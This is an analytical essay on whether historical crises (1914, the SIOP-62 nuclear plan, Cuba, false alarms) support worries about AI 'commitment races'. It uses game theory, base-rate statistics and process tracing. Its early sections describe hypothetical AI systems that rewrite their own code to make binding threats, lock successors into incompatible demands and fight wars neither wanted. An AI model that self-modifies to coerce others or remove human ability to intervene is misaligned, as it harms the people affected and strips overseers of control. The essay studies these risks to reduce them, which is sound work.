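# What a handful of historical crises can show about the dangers of early commitment

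## The argument from past crises to AI commitments

In bargaining theory, a commitment is an act that makes it impossible for an agent to depart later from a stated or planned course, or leaves the agent worse off for doing so. A government can commit itself by signing a treaty that carries penalties, a company by signing a contract, and a general by burning the bridge behind his own troops. Researchers on artificial intelligence are interested in commitments because software may be able to bind itself far more tightly than people can. Some of them fear that advanced AI systems will commit too early and become locked into conflict with one another. People who share this fear sometimes cite history, above all the outbreak of the First World War in 1914 and the nuclear confrontations of the Cold War. On their reading, governments had committed themselves in advance and then met situations that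 their plans did not fit.

### Why an agent might bind itself

In the classic account, *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the American economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that a bargainer can do better by having fewer options. He imagined a buyer who values a house at $20,000 but wants to pay only $16,000. If the buyer merely announces that he will go no higher, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party and will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. A seller who has seen the bet must either accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

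The bet works only if the seller learns of it and is still free to give way. Schelling saw that a bargainer may commit to a position beyond anything the other side can concede, and that the talks then break down.

Cold War strategists made the same point with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. Clifton (2020), in *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, a research agenda for the Center on Long-Term Risk, an organisation that studies how to prevent conflict between AI systems, gives the game these payoffs (the first driver's comes first in each pair):

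| | Second driver swerves | Second driver goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| First driver swerves | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| First driver goes straight | 1, −1 | −10, −10 |

A driver's best reply is to swerve if the other is certain to go straight, losing 1 instead of 10, and to go straight if the other is certain to swerve. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and each driver prefers a different one. In a third stable outcome, both choose at random. If the other driver goes straight with probability *q*, swerving yields −*q* on average and going straight yields 1 − 11*q*. These are equal when *q* is one tenth, so each driver goes straight one time in ten and averages −0.1, and the two crash once in a hundred games.

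A driver can do much better than −0.1 by tearing out his steering wheel and throwing it where the other driver can see it. This is a rigid commitment, one that leaves no practical way to adjust if circumstances turn out differently than expected, and the other driver's best reply is to swerve. But both drivers can reason this way, and if each throws out his wheel before seeing what the other has done, both lose 10.

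Suppose a driver can either throw out his wheel now or keep it and expect a draw if the other driver has kept hers. Let *p* be the chance that she has already thrown hers out without his seeing it, and let *L* be the loss from a crash. Throwing out the wheel gives him a better result on average if *p* is below 1/*L*, which is one in ten with the payoffs above. The threshold falls as the crash gets worse but never reaches zero, so a driver who is confident of being first still has reason to hurry. This is a commitment race, in which each side gains by binding itself before the other does, so both may bind themselves to incompatible demands.

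Deterrence means dissuading an opponent from an act by threatening a harmful response. Once the opponent has acted anyway, carrying out the threat would hurt the threatener and undo nothing. An opponent who foresees this will discount the threat, as Clifton shows with a small game in which a rational threatener never carries out a threat that has failed. One way around this is to commit in advance, using plans or machinery that respond without a fresh decision. This makes the threat convincing, but also dangerous if a warning of the opponent's act is false.

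Commitment can also be useful. Clifton lists the inability to commit credibly to a peace settlement among the standard explanations for why rational states fight, and notes that enforceable contracts seem to have brought large gains from trade.

### The cases people usually cite

The usual examples of the danger of early commitment are four episodes or groups of episodes. All of them involve a crisis or preparations for one. Political scientists use "crisis" to mean a confrontation between states in which at least one side has made a challenge and people think war is possible.

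Austria-Hungary declared war on Serbia on 28 July 1914, and within a week Germany, Russia, France and Britain were at war too. The general staffs had already planned, down to the railway timetables, how they would call up and move their armies. Germany's plan opened with an attack on France even if the quarrel was with Russia.

SIOP-62, the Single Integrated Operational Plan for fiscal year 1962, was the first United States war plan to combine the nuclear weapons of all the armed services in one coordinated strike. It left the president little room to hold back part of the attack, and its targets included China even if China stayed out of the war.

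In October 1962 the United States discovered Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy answered with a naval blockade. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, withdrew the missiles in return for a public promise not to invade the island and a private assurance that American missiles would leave Turkey.

Warning systems on both sides also gave false alarms of attack. For example, exercise data triggered an American alarm in November 1979, and a satellite system produced a Soviet one in September 1983. Both times, officers concluded that the alarm was false before anyone launched a weapon.

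Only the first of these episodes ended in a great war. The others are included as cases where rigid plans might have led to disaster, and they need much more interpretation before they count as evidence.

### How AI writers state the danger

*The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019), a post on the web forum LessWrong, popularized the phrase "commitment race" in AI circles. Kokotajlo considers agents that choose only by the expected consequences of their actions and do not care how their options came about. Such agents threaten others when they expect to gain by it and give in to credible threats when resisting would be worse. The first agent to commit can therefore steer the choices of those that commit later.

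He adds that whether an agent commits "first" really depends on how much it has learned about the other's commitments when it makes its own, rather than on clock time, because it will adapt to whatever it has learned. So each agent does better individually by committing while it still knows little, even though the agents would do better collectively if they all studied the world and each other before committing.

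In his example, two artificial general intelligences (systems with at least roughly human breadth of ability) think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution as its threshold, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Both rules are respectable, but they can give different splits. Years later the two systems meet and end up in an all-out war that neither wanted.

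Kokotajlo takes up the objection that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today, so that one might expect the same of AI. He replies that:

- an AI could make a devastating commitment simply by altering its code;
- it could make the commitment credible more easily than a person can;
- some AI systems may be harder to retaliate against;
- concern for reputation may restrain them less;
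- brutal threats and costly fights do occur among humans, especially where no authority stands over them.

Only the last of these draws on human history, and Kokotajlo names no specific event. He describes the whole post as "strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held" and ends it unsure whether the problem is a big one.

Clifton took up the idea a few months later and sketched a remedy. An agent could commit to carrying out its threat only if the other side refuses a particular split, rather than whenever the other side refuses to give up the whole prize. If both agents pick the split by the same rule, both do better than in the original game and neither carries out its threat. Clifton concedes that the remedy is brittle because it fails if the agents use different rules, as they do in Kokotajlo's example. He also finds that openness can either hinder commitments or make them effective.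 A country under close watch will struggle to build a doomsday device unnoticed, but a driver in a game of chicken gains nothing by throwing out the steering wheel unless the other driver can see it.

In the Center's April 2026 *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni supposes that two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource, and that neither can verify the other's demand until some time after it is locked in. Both may then lock in 60% before either sees what the other has done. The demands would add up to 120%, and neither successor could back down.

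DiGiovanni doubts that it is enough for each AI to promise to drop its demand if it discovers a clash, because each may reason that a rival who knows of this promise will exploit it by demanding more. He favours a "safe Pareto improvement", an idea he credits to Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer, who published it in 2022. This is a change in how the parties bargain that leaves all of them better off whatever their original strategies were. For instance, they might agree that if bargaining fails, they will honour the result of a simulated war instead of fighting a real one. Both could still demand 60%, but the clash would do them far less harm.

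DiGiovanni thinks capable AIs will probably adopt such arrangements without anyone's help. He worries that early systems, or the people in charge of them, will first make crude commitments that rule the arrangements out. He does not conclude that everyone should put off committing. Surrogate goals, another such arrangement, give an AI a substitute goal for opponents to threaten in place of what it really values. They arguably work only if the AI adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitment. The Center on Long-Term Risk also cautions, in the version of the agenda it posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, that efforts to prevent lock-out could "excessively delay commitments" that would have helped.

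*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, is a broader survey. It treats commitment as "dual-use" because the ability that lets an agent make a credible promise also lets it make a credible threat. Its section on commitment adds a motive for delegation that the driving game leaves out. Some threats are believable only to the extent that no human can step in and stop them, so an actor who wants to be believed has a reason to hand the decision to a machine. The report proposes, among other remedies, limits on the kinds of commitment AI agents may make and methods for renegotiating commitments when circumstances change.

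### Where these texts use history

These writers argue mostly from game theory. Kokotajlo's examples are a board game with a friend and a toddler's threat to hold her breath until she got candy. Clifton proposes nuclear deterrence, ransomware, hostage-taking and extortion rackets as subjects for future case studies, but calls it "unclear how informative" they would be about AI systems. He thinks they may be more informative where humans remain part of the decision. He also cites an argument that some uses of formal models in Cold War strategy did more harm than good. DiGiovanni's only historical examples are single combat and "counting coup", a custom in which Plains Indian warriors won honour by touching an enemy without killing him. He offers them as precedents for safe Pareto improvements. None of the three mentions the July 1914 mobilizations, SIOP-62 or the Cuban crisis.

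Hammond and colleagues come closest to arguing from cases. They describe Perimeter, the Soviet system often called "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership had been put out of action. They also describe an incident in the 2003 Iraq war, when an automated American missile defence system shot down a British aircraft and killed both men aboard. Neither is a clear example of rigid commitment leading to disaster. Perimeter never launched a retaliatory strike, so it shows that a state was willing to build such a system but little about the consequences of building one. The 2003 incident did not involve a rigid commitment, because the operators had a minute to override the machine and chose to trust it.

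In a footnote to their discussion of commitment, they present the First World War as a possible result of too little ability to commit. They cite the hypothesis that German fear of Russia's growing power was a major cause of the war, and suggest that the two countries might have avoided fighting if Russia had been able to commit credibly not to expand. Too much commitment could also have contributed, since a state can be locked into a war plan and still be unable to make a believable promise of restraint. Anyone who cites 1914 as a warning against commitment therefore has to say which commitments they mean.

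### The historical argument, reconstructed

The argument from past crises therefore has to be reconstructed from parts. The version below is as strong as seems fair, and none of the four texts states it in this form.

1. Rigid commitments caused disaster in 1914 and nearly caused it in the Cold War.
2. These cases are representative of what rigid commitments do in crises.
3. More flexibility would have made things go better.
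4. The same mechanism will operate among AI systems.
5. The time in which people can still influence how AI systems make commitments is short.

If all five hold, work on AI commitments and on reducing conflict between AI systems is urgent.

Game theory shows that agents who reason well can lock each other into a disaster. But nobody can work out from the payoffs how often real decision-makers get into such a position, or how often they find a way out that the model omits. A good historical record could help answer both questions. It would also bear on the objection that costly fights are rare, which Kokotajlo answers mainly with conjectures about AI.

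The claims about causes and about flexibility are both counterfactual claims about what would have happened under different conditions, but they are separate. Even if a rigid plan brought on a war, a looser plan might have brought it on too, or might have weakened deterrence and invited a challenge that the rigid plan had prevented.

Judging whether the four famous cases are representative requires a base rate, which the cases themselves do not provide. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs across all comparable situations, including those in which nothing happened.

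The last two premises concern AI, so archival work on 1914 cannot establish them. Several of Kokotajlo's replies give reasons to think that AI systems would be worse placed than states. But the conditional commitments that DiGiovanni discusses might give AI systems ways out that foreign ministries never had. The best support in these texts for the premise that time is short is DiGiovanni's argument about lock-out, and he says only that some of the research "might be time-sensitive".

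A single case should change a reader's opinion only as much as its likelihood ratio warrants, which is how much more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a reader gives a probability of 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, to the claim that rigid commitments make a crisis much more likely to end in war. She then studies a crisis that ended in war and finds that both sides had rigid plans. If she would expect to find such plans in 80% of wars if the claim is true and in 40% if it is false (the figures are invented), the likelihood ratio is 80/40, or 2. Multiplying her odds by 2 gives 2 to 4, which raises her probability from 20% to about 33%.

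Now suppose that great powers in those decades generally had rigid plans, so she would expect to find them in 80% of wars whether or not they did any harm. The ratio then falls to 1, and she should stay at 20%, however vivid or well documented the case is.

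## What a few cases can establish

People cite past crises to show that something can happen, how often it happens, or what causes it. One well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, but it may show almost nothing about how often. What it shows about causes depends on the evidence that survives from inside the crisis.

### SIOP-62 as proof of possibility

SIOP-62, the American nuclear war plan, took effect in April 1961. General Lyman Lemnitzer briefed President Kennedy on it that September, during a crisis over West Berlin. Lemnitzer was chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. The text of his briefing survives, with cuts, as the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *The JCS Single Integrated Operational Plan—1962 (SIOP-62)* (1961).

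The planners had begun with more than 80,000 potential targets, selected 3,729 installations and covered these with 1,060 aiming points. Lemnitzer described 14 options, which differed mainly in how long the forces had to prepare. With almost no warning, 1,004 bombers and missiles could launch immediately with 1,685 weapons. With 14 hours or more to prepare, 2,244 could launch with 3,267 weapons. *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (Burr 2007) gives 16 options and a longest preparation time of 28 hours. In both accounts, options with more preparation time assigned more weapons to the same list of targets.

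Kennedy could spare non-defensive targets in the Soviet satellite states, and in principle he could order that nobody aim directly at cities. But the Chiefs told him that the plan was "designed for execution as a whole" and that carrying out only part of it meant accepting "certain grave risks". Later waves of bombers relied on earlier ones to destroy the defences in their path. Nobody could quickly rework the plan once the order had gone out, and weapons held in reserve might not survive. The Chiefs also doubted that Soviet leaders could tell a purely military attack from a total one, because fallout would spread and many military targets lay close to cities. They argued that more options would cause confusion just when an enemy strike had wrecked communications.

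Several people who had to approve the plan or live with it were uneasy. *The Creation of SIOP-62* (Burr, 2004) recounts that President Eisenhower, whose military drew up the plan, told an aide that it frightened the devil out of him. General David Shoup, the head of the Marine Corps, asked what would happen if China was not in the war. General Thomas Power, whose staff had written the plan, reportedly hoped that nobody would think of leaving China out, "because it would really screw up the plan".

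The most detailed criticism was the White House's *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin* (1961), a memorandum by Carl Kaysen, an economist on Kennedy's staff. Under the plan, the forces on alert alone were expected to kill 37% of the Soviet population, and the full force 54%. Kaysen asked whether this would be a sensible next step if Soviet troops threw back three Western divisions on the German border. He also worried about false alarms. Bombers would fly for about six hours before reaching the last point at which commanders could recall them, and if they turned back, they would need about eight hours on the ground. Commanders who feared that gap in readiness might be tempted to keep treating a false alarm as real.

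General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military representative, passed him a summary of this memorandum, which appears in the State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Volume VIII, National Security Policy*. It describes SIOP-62 as "a rigid, all-purpose plan" and says that once the alert force had taken off, nobody could hold back selected parts of it. The same day, in *Memorandum from Gen. Taylor to Gen. Lemnitzer, September 19*, Taylor forwarded questions for Power to answer in front of the president, including whether Kennedy could exclude whole areas from the attack or stop it if the enemy surrendered.

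The surviving record of that meeting is short, and Burr (2001), in *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration*, finds little in it that bears on the questions. Lemnitzer replied to the criticisms in October. He agreed that flexibility was needed but thought too few American weapons could survive an attack to allow much of it yet. He had already acknowledged the need in June, when he told the Secretary of Defense that the Chiefs wanted greater control over any response (Lemnitzer 1961, *Memorandum from Gen. Lemnitzer to McNamara, June 15*). Burr concludes that Kennedy had no military alternative to a massive attack. That is slightly too strong, since Kennedy could have ordered some strikes withheld, though his commanders had warned him that doing so might endanger the nation's survival.

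SIOP-62 was a rigid commitment about how to fight, because it removed most of the choices between no nuclear attack and an enormous one. It did not commit the United States to going to war, since the president had to authorise the attack and was free to refuse. The government also did not publicise the plan's details, whereas a driver in the game of Chicken has to let the other driver see the commitment. As far as Burr knows, the plan's name did not appear in print until December 1973, although the general threat of massive retaliation was public.

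Within those limits, the case shows conclusively that governments can bind themselves this way, because the plan Lemnitzer described did so. The record also counts against the idea that capable officials will always see the danger and keep their options open, since Eisenhower and his science adviser saw much of the danger and the plan still went into force.

A few cases can't show how often such plans end in disaster. The historian David Rosenberg, whom Burr quotes, called SIOP-62 "an American Schlieffen Plan", after the German war plan of 1914. The two plans may have been equally inflexible, but only the German one was carried out. SIOP-63 replaced SIOP-62 on 1 August 1962 and was in force during the Cuban missile crisis that October. It had five main attack options, which one insider later dismissed as "five choices for massive retaliation".

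As evidence about outcomes, SIOP-62 is a single trial without a disaster. If 95% of such plans led to nuclear war, one in twenty would still end peacefully, and SIOP-62 could be one of those. At the usual 5% significance level, this case rules out neither a disaster rate of 95% nor a rate of zero.

### Estimating how often

A longer record might help. There has been no nuclear war in the 81 years since the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. An observed frequency of zero doesn't mean the risk was zero, and statisticians have several ways to estimate the risk from such a record.

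One method is to ask how high the annual chance could have been before 81 quiet years in a row became surprising. If every year carries the same chance *p*, independently of the others, the probability of such a run is (1 − *p*)⁸¹. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 3.6%, and is lower still for any higher *p*. So about 3.6% is a 95% upper bound on the annual chance, not a best guess.

A best guess requires an assumption about what was plausible before the count began. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace started by assuming that every possible chance, from zero to certainty, was equally likely. After *n* years with *s* wars, his rule gives the chance of war next year as (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2), as if there had been two more years, one with a war and one without. Here it gives 1/83, or about 1.2%.

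The British statistician Harold Jeffreys proposed a starting assumption that puts more weight near zero and near certainty. He designed it so that the answer would be the same whether the unknown is measured as a probability or, say, as odds. It adds half an imaginary year of each kind, which gives 0.5/82, or about 0.6%.

| Method | Chance of nuclear war per year | Equivalent to one war in |
|---|---|---|
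| 95% upper bound | 3.6% | 28 years |
| Laplace's rule | 1.2% | 83 years |
| Jeffreys prior | 0.6% | 164 years |

Laplace's figure is twice Jeffreys's, although both use the same data, because with no wars to count, the result depends heavily on the starting assumption. All three calculations also treat 1962 as no more dangerous than 1995. Analysts who want more data sometimes count near misses too, but they then have to decide how close each one came to war.

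A more basic difficulty is that these figures concern war rather than commitments. Rigid commitments can last for years without a war, and wars can begin without them. To learn whether commitments make war more likely, one would have to compare periods with and without them.

Even that comparison can mislead when the count is zero throughout. Suppose, for illustration, that great powers had rigid nuclear plans in 20 of the 81 years and flexible ones in the other 61. The upper bound would be about 13.9% a year for the rigid period and 4.8% for the flexible one. Rigid plans would look almost three times as dangerous only because they were in place for fewer years.

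A more direct method is to count the commitments themselves. If a researcher examines four rigid commitments and judges that three ended badly, the natural estimate is that 75% of such commitments end badly. But the exact 95% interval, which the statisticians Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson introduced in 1934, runs from about 19% to 99%. Three or more bad endings in four would occur only 2.5% of the time if the true share were at the lower end, as would three or fewer if it were at the upper end. Rigid commitments might therefore usually turn out well, or nearly always turn out badly. With 30 bad endings in 40 cases, the estimate would still be 75%, but the interval would shrink to roughly 59% to 87%.

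The result also depends on what counts as ending badly, which no statistical formula can settle. Of the four usual examples, only 1914 ended in a great war. If only that one counts, one case in four ended badly, and the interval runs from about 0.6% to 81%. If two of the frightening episodes that stopped short of war also count, the figure is back to three in four.

Both intervals assume that the researcher drew the cases at random from all the rigid commitments ever made. But the famous cases aren't a random sample, because people remember them for being frightening, while a threat that quietly deterred an attack may leave no crisis to remember. The intervals account for chance variation in random sampling, but they don't correct for this bias.

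### Tracing causes inside a case

Knowing exactly how often early commitments ended badly would not show that the commitments were to blame. To judge whether they were, historians and political scientists often look within a case for evidence that would be likely under one explanation and unlikely under its rivals. Political scientists call this process tracing. Detectives work in a similar way, and can learn a good deal about who committed a murder by investigating that murder alone.

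Stephen Van Evera's *Guide to Methods for Students of Political Science* (1997) distinguishes several tests by what passing or failing them would show. In a hoop test, the researcher looks for something that should be there if the explanation is right, such as a suspect's presence in town on the day of the crime. Its absence is strong evidence against the explanation, but finding it proves little because plenty of innocent people were in town too. In a smoking-gun test, the researcher looks for something that would strongly support the explanation, such as the suspect being found with the gun in his hand. Most murderers avoid being caught like that, so the absence of such evidence does little to clear him.

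Both tests are easy to restate as likelihood ratios. The percentages below are invented.

| Test | Chance of finding the evidence if the explanation is true | Chance if it is false | Ratio if found | Ratio if missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.1 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 5% | 6 | 0.74 |

SIOP-62 led to no war, so it cannot show how rigid plans cause wars. But how well the case fits the worry about AI depends partly on why the plan was so rigid. Its makers may have wanted a threat that Soviet leaders would believe, in line with Schelling's theory of bargaining, or they may have seen no safe way to vary an attack that involved thousands of weapons. Only the first motive could drive a commitment race.

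If deterrence was the reason for the rigidity, somebody in the debate should have argued that flexibility would weaken deterrence. The explanation passes this hoop test. According to the State Department volume, Kaysen attributed the rigidity partly to a fear that the Soviet Union would learn of American flexibility and that deterrence would suffer. But Kaysen was a critic describing what the planners believed, and he also cited other motives. The military believed that the Soviet Union would strike cities whatever the United States did, and it feared that surviving forces might not know what to attack if a surprise strike had destroyed their headquarters.

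Power's remark about China is closer to a smoking gun for the other explanation. He was worried that the plan would break down, not about how it would look to Moscow. Using the ratio of 6 from the table, a reader who began with even odds would now put the probability that coordination was the main reason at about 86%.

She should probably not go that far, because the remark comes from a history that Fred Kaplan based partly on interviews. Suppose his informants had a one in ten chance of telling such a story even if Power never said it. The chance of finding the story in the record would then be 37% if the explanation is true and 14.5% if it is false. The ratio of these chances drops from 6 to about 2.6, and her confidence drops to about 72%.

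Lemnitzer's briefing also points to coordination, but he was defending the plan and had reason to present its rigidity as a technical necessity. Decades later Admiral Roy Johnson, who had been deputy director of the planning staff, gave a less flattering reason in an interview that Burr quotes. He said "overkill" had built up the prestige of the Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile force, and helped it get a larger budget. That may also be true. Process tracing compares the explanations a researcher has thought of, and more than one of them can be partly right.

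In *Designing Social Inquiry* (1994), Gary King, Robert Keohane and Sidney Verba made the best-known objection to drawing causal conclusions from one case. They argued that a single observation cannot test a causal claim well, because most outcomes have more than one cause, researchers measure things imperfectly, and chance plays a part in social life. In 1914, for example, alliances, railway timetables, domestic politics and fear of Russia's growth were all present at once, and researchers cannot tell from the single outcome how much each mattered. King, Keohane and Verba did see value in process tracing as a way to find more observations within a case. But they warned that a demand to trace every causal step leads to an infinite regress, because there is always another step to explain between any two.

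David Collier, Henry Brady and Jason Seawright replied in *Rethinking Social Inquiry* (2004) that this treats all evidence as if it were a row in a table. Some evidence does have that form, with the same few variables recorded for every case. Other evidence, such as a letter showing what a minister knew when he gave an order, helps explain how an outcome came about and is useful even without a hundred similar letters. Andrew Bennett, who set out the method at length with Alexander George, argues similarly that a single document can rule out several rival explanations, and that adding more documents doesn't help if they fit all the explanations equally well.

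These replies seem right about explaining a single case. The regress is also less serious than it sounds, because a researcher can stop once the remaining rival explanations predict the same evidence. But her probabilities are still judgements, and knowing the outcome can easily bias them. She can guard against this by writing down what each explanation predicts before she consults the archives.

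The replies are less useful to anyone who wants to generalise. Even knowing exactly why one foreign ministry refused to back down would not show how many others would have done the same, or what would have happened if the minister had had more choice.

### Learning from rare events

The events that armies, airlines and historians most need to understand are rare. James March, Lee Sproull and Michal Tamuz (1991) studied how organisations cope with this problem in *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*. One way is to learn more from each event. An organisation can study the decisions and expectations along the way as well as the final result, collect interpretations from people who saw the event differently, and judge the event by more than one standard of success.

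The "or fewer" in the title refers to learning from events that did not happen, including ones that almost happened and ones that organisations only imagine. March and his colleagues reasoned that what happened is only one draw from the many things that might have happened. An organisation that learns only from the result may be learning mostly from luck.

Cold War governments often studied imagined wars. Burr describes a special committee under Eisenhower that imagined a different nuclear war each year and estimated the consequences. Its 1958 study assumed one weapon for every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. Eisenhower was evidently appalled and ordered a comparison of alternative sets of targets. Kaysen's scenario of recalled bombers was also imagined, and it exposed a weakness in SIOP-62 without an actual false launch.

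But people build their own assumptions into the events they imagine. Eisenhower ordered the comparison because the scale of destruction alarmed him, yet it concluded that the United States could prevail only by attacking a mixture of military and urban-industrial targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff then cited that conclusion to Kennedy as a reason for carrying out the plan as a whole, which would have caused destruction on a vast scale.

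March and his colleagues drew a distinction between reliable and valid learning that fits this episode. Learning is reliable when members of an organisation come to share a stable interpretation of events, and valid when the interpretation helps them understand, predict and control what happens. An organisation's learning can be reliable without being valid. They recommended their methods as useful but did not guarantee that an organisation using them would reach the truth, or even survive.

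Close study of one crisis can produce hundreds of observations, but we learn less from them than we would from hundreds of separate crises, because the observations all involve the same leaders, weapons and circumstances. Separate cases can overlap in the same way. The Cuban confrontation and the false alarms of 1979 and 1983 involved the same two superpowers, and the staff that wrote SIOP-62 later wrote SIOP-63.

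Statisticians measure the loss by calculating an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would carry as much information as a set of related ones. If *n* cases are independent, the variance of their average (a measure of how far it tends to stray from the truth) is the variance of a single case divided by *n*. If every pair of cases has a correlation of *r*, the variance of the average is larger by a factor of 1 + (*n* − 1)*r*. The effective sample size is therefore

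*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*).

Ten cases with a correlation of 0.5 between them are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent cases. Four are worth 1.6, and a fifth would raise this only to about 1.7. Adding more cases of the same kind hardly helps, because at that correlation the total can never reach 2.

Nobody has measured the correlation between great-power crises, and it surely varies from pair to pair. The formula also applies to averages and frequencies, not to a document that helps decide between explanations, although two documents from the same office may repeat the same belief. Still, the formula suggests that a researcher who wants to know how often commitments go wrong would learn little from another superpower confrontation. Cases from unrelated settings, such as the hostage-taking and extortion rackets that Clifton proposed for study, should add more, provided that commitments work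 similarly enough there for the cases to be counted together.

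## Commitments that never led to a crisis

If a government promises to defend a small neighbour and no rival tests the promise, historians have no crisis to study. A list of crises therefore omits the commitments that every rival respected.

Leaving out commitments that never led to a crisis can distort the conclusions, because the firmness of a commitment can affect both whether a rival challenges it and what happens afterwards. Political scientists call this a selection effect, which arises when the factor that brings a case into the record also influences its outcome.

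Choosing cases by their outcome causes similar trouble in other fields. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Barbara Geddes (1990) examined a once common belief that poor countries grow faster if their governments repress organised labour. Scholars had based the idea on a few success stories, such as Taiwan and South Korea. When Geddes looked at a much larger group of developing countries, including some that had grown slowly, the relationship largely disappeared. A reader who starts with the First World War and works back to the mobilization timetables risks the same mistake, because she has not looked at the years when general staffs had similar timetables and nobody went to war.

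### General and immediate deterrence

In 1977 the political scientist Patrick Morgan distinguished general deterrence from immediate deterrence. General deterrence works when a state that might have made a threat or moved its troops decides against it. Immediate deterrence comes only after a challenge, when the defending state makes a threat of its own in the hope that the challenger will go no further. Since a crisis begins with a challenge, a historian's list of crises leaves out the cases in which general deterrence worked.

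Traditional theory held that more credible threats deter better in both general and immediate deterrence, where a credible threat is one the challenger thinks the defender is likely to carry out. In *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, Fearon (2002) accepted that this may be right for general deterrence, but argued that in a collection of crises the most credible threats should fail most often.

Fearon's argument starts from the risk of bluffing. A leader who threatens a neighbour and then backs down may face criticism at home for weakness, which Fearon calls an audience cost. Leaders who are ready to fight need not worry much about this because, unlike bluffers, they don't expect to back down.

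Fearon (1994), in *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests*, formalized this idea, and a simplified version of the model shows why some challengers make threats and others don't. Suppose a challenger would gain 4 if the defender gave way, and would lose 6 by making a threat and then backing down in public. Let *q* be the chance that the defender resists, and assume that a defender who resists never gives way later. For a challenger who is unwilling to fight, the expected gain from a threat is 4(1 − *q*) − 6*q*, or 4 − 10*q*. Doing nothing yields 0, so bluffing is better than doing nothing only if *q* is below 40%.

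If the commitment looks loose and *q* is 30%, a bluffer can expect to gain 1, and every kind of challenger has a reason to make a challenge. If it looks firm and *q* is 90%, a bluffer can expect to lose 5. Only challengers willing to fight can then expect a gain, and only if they would lose less than about 0.44 in a war, a ninth of what they hope to gain.

Firm commitments mostly face determined challengers. These challengers expected resistance, so a further threat is unlikely to stop them. The defender has little to gain by bluffing against them, so any threat it makes is probably sincere. When a commitment is loose, both sides may be bluffing. The defender's threat is then less believable but works more often, because the challenger was hoping for an easy gain and does not want a war over it.

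Fearon thinks a more credible threat would still be more likely to succeed if everything else about a crisis stayed the same. He is comparing different crises with one another, so none of this means that firmness makes a threat fail.

He also distinguishes costly signals, which show how much a state already cares about an issue, from commitments in Schelling's sense, which change what the state will want to do later. The sorting should happen with either one, since a challenger responds to how likely resistance seems, whatever the reason.

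The dispute over Venezuela in 1902 and 1903 is an example of an easy success. Germany used gunships to press the Venezuelan government to pay its debts. The Germans expected no American resistance, because the American secretary of state had told them that the United States would not oppose force as long as nobody took territory. Then the United States concentrated a large fleet in the Caribbean, and President Theodore Roosevelt and his diplomats issued veiled warnings. Germany accepted arbitration, although it is doubtful that Roosevelt would have gone to war. Fearon contrasts this with July 1914, when Austria-Hungary expected Serbia to fight and threatened it anyway.

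### The dispute over 58 crises

Fearon wanted to explain a disagreement between two pairs of political scientists. Paul Huth and Bruce Russett had listed 58 crises, beginning in 1885, in which one state threatened another and a third state threatened to fight on the victim's behalf. They judged that the defender's threat had succeeded in 34 (59%). Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein reviewed an earlier version of the list, which contained 51 of the 58. They accepted only 10 cases as genuine tests of deterrence and found at most two successes.

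Both pairs defined success as the challenger holding back because the defender had persuaded it that the consequences would be unacceptable, but they disagreed about evidence. Huth and Russett relied on visible behaviour such as public threats and troop movements. Lebow and Stein replied that governments move troops for many reasons, and they wanted documents or similar proof that the challenger had seriously intended to attack. They rejected the Moroccan crisis of 1911 because they thought Germany had never seriously considered attacking France, and Iraq's threat to Kuwait in 1961 because it was probably a bluff.

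Lebow and Stein concluded that threats in a crisis rarely work. They argued that the cause is psychological, because leaders with a strong motive to issue a challenge tend to ignore warnings or react violently to them.

Fearon thought Lebow and Stein's result was what one should expect from rational leaders. By excluding cases in which either side might have been bluffing, Lebow and Stein had removed the opportunists, the challengers most likely to back down. The remaining cases had determined challengers facing serious defenders, and his theory predicts that threats will usually fail in such cases.

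A more mundane explanation also fits. Proof that a state meant to attack is easiest to find when the state did attack, so strict standards of proof would remove more successes than failures even if challengers did not sort themselves.

The count also depends on what a researcher thinks the threat was meant to prevent. In the Munich crisis of 1938, Hitler did not attack Czechoslovakia, partly because Britain and France might fight, but he still obtained its Sudetenland border region. Huth and Russett called this a failure of deterrence because the defenders had made large concessions under threat. Lebow and Stein first called it a partial success because Hitler had not attacked, but later reclassified it as a failure. Fearon points out that states in a crisis usually bargain over many possible settlements. A threat may therefore do some good by reducing what the challenger gets, even if the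 challenger never planned to attack.

Fearon's 1994 article is a better test of the selection argument because it looks for patterns that the older theory does not predict. If something visible before a crisis, such as an alliance, suggests that the defender will fight, the older theory predicts that the defender's threats will succeed more often. Fearon predicts that they will succeed less often in the crises that do occur, because the alliance has already deterred the less determined challengers.

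He checked four such signs. The middle column below covers the 24 crises in which the defender's threat failed, and the right-hand column covers all 58. A correlation of 1 means that two things always go together, and −1 means that one always excludes the other.

| Sign of the defender's interest | Correlation with the defender choosing to fight | Correlation with its threat succeeding |
|---|---|---|
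| Alliance with the threatened state | 0.17 | −0.12 |
| Close to the threatened state | 0.44 | −0.17 |
| Share of the defender's trade | 0.45 | 0.02 |
| Share of the threatened state's arms supplies | −0.20 | 0.14 |

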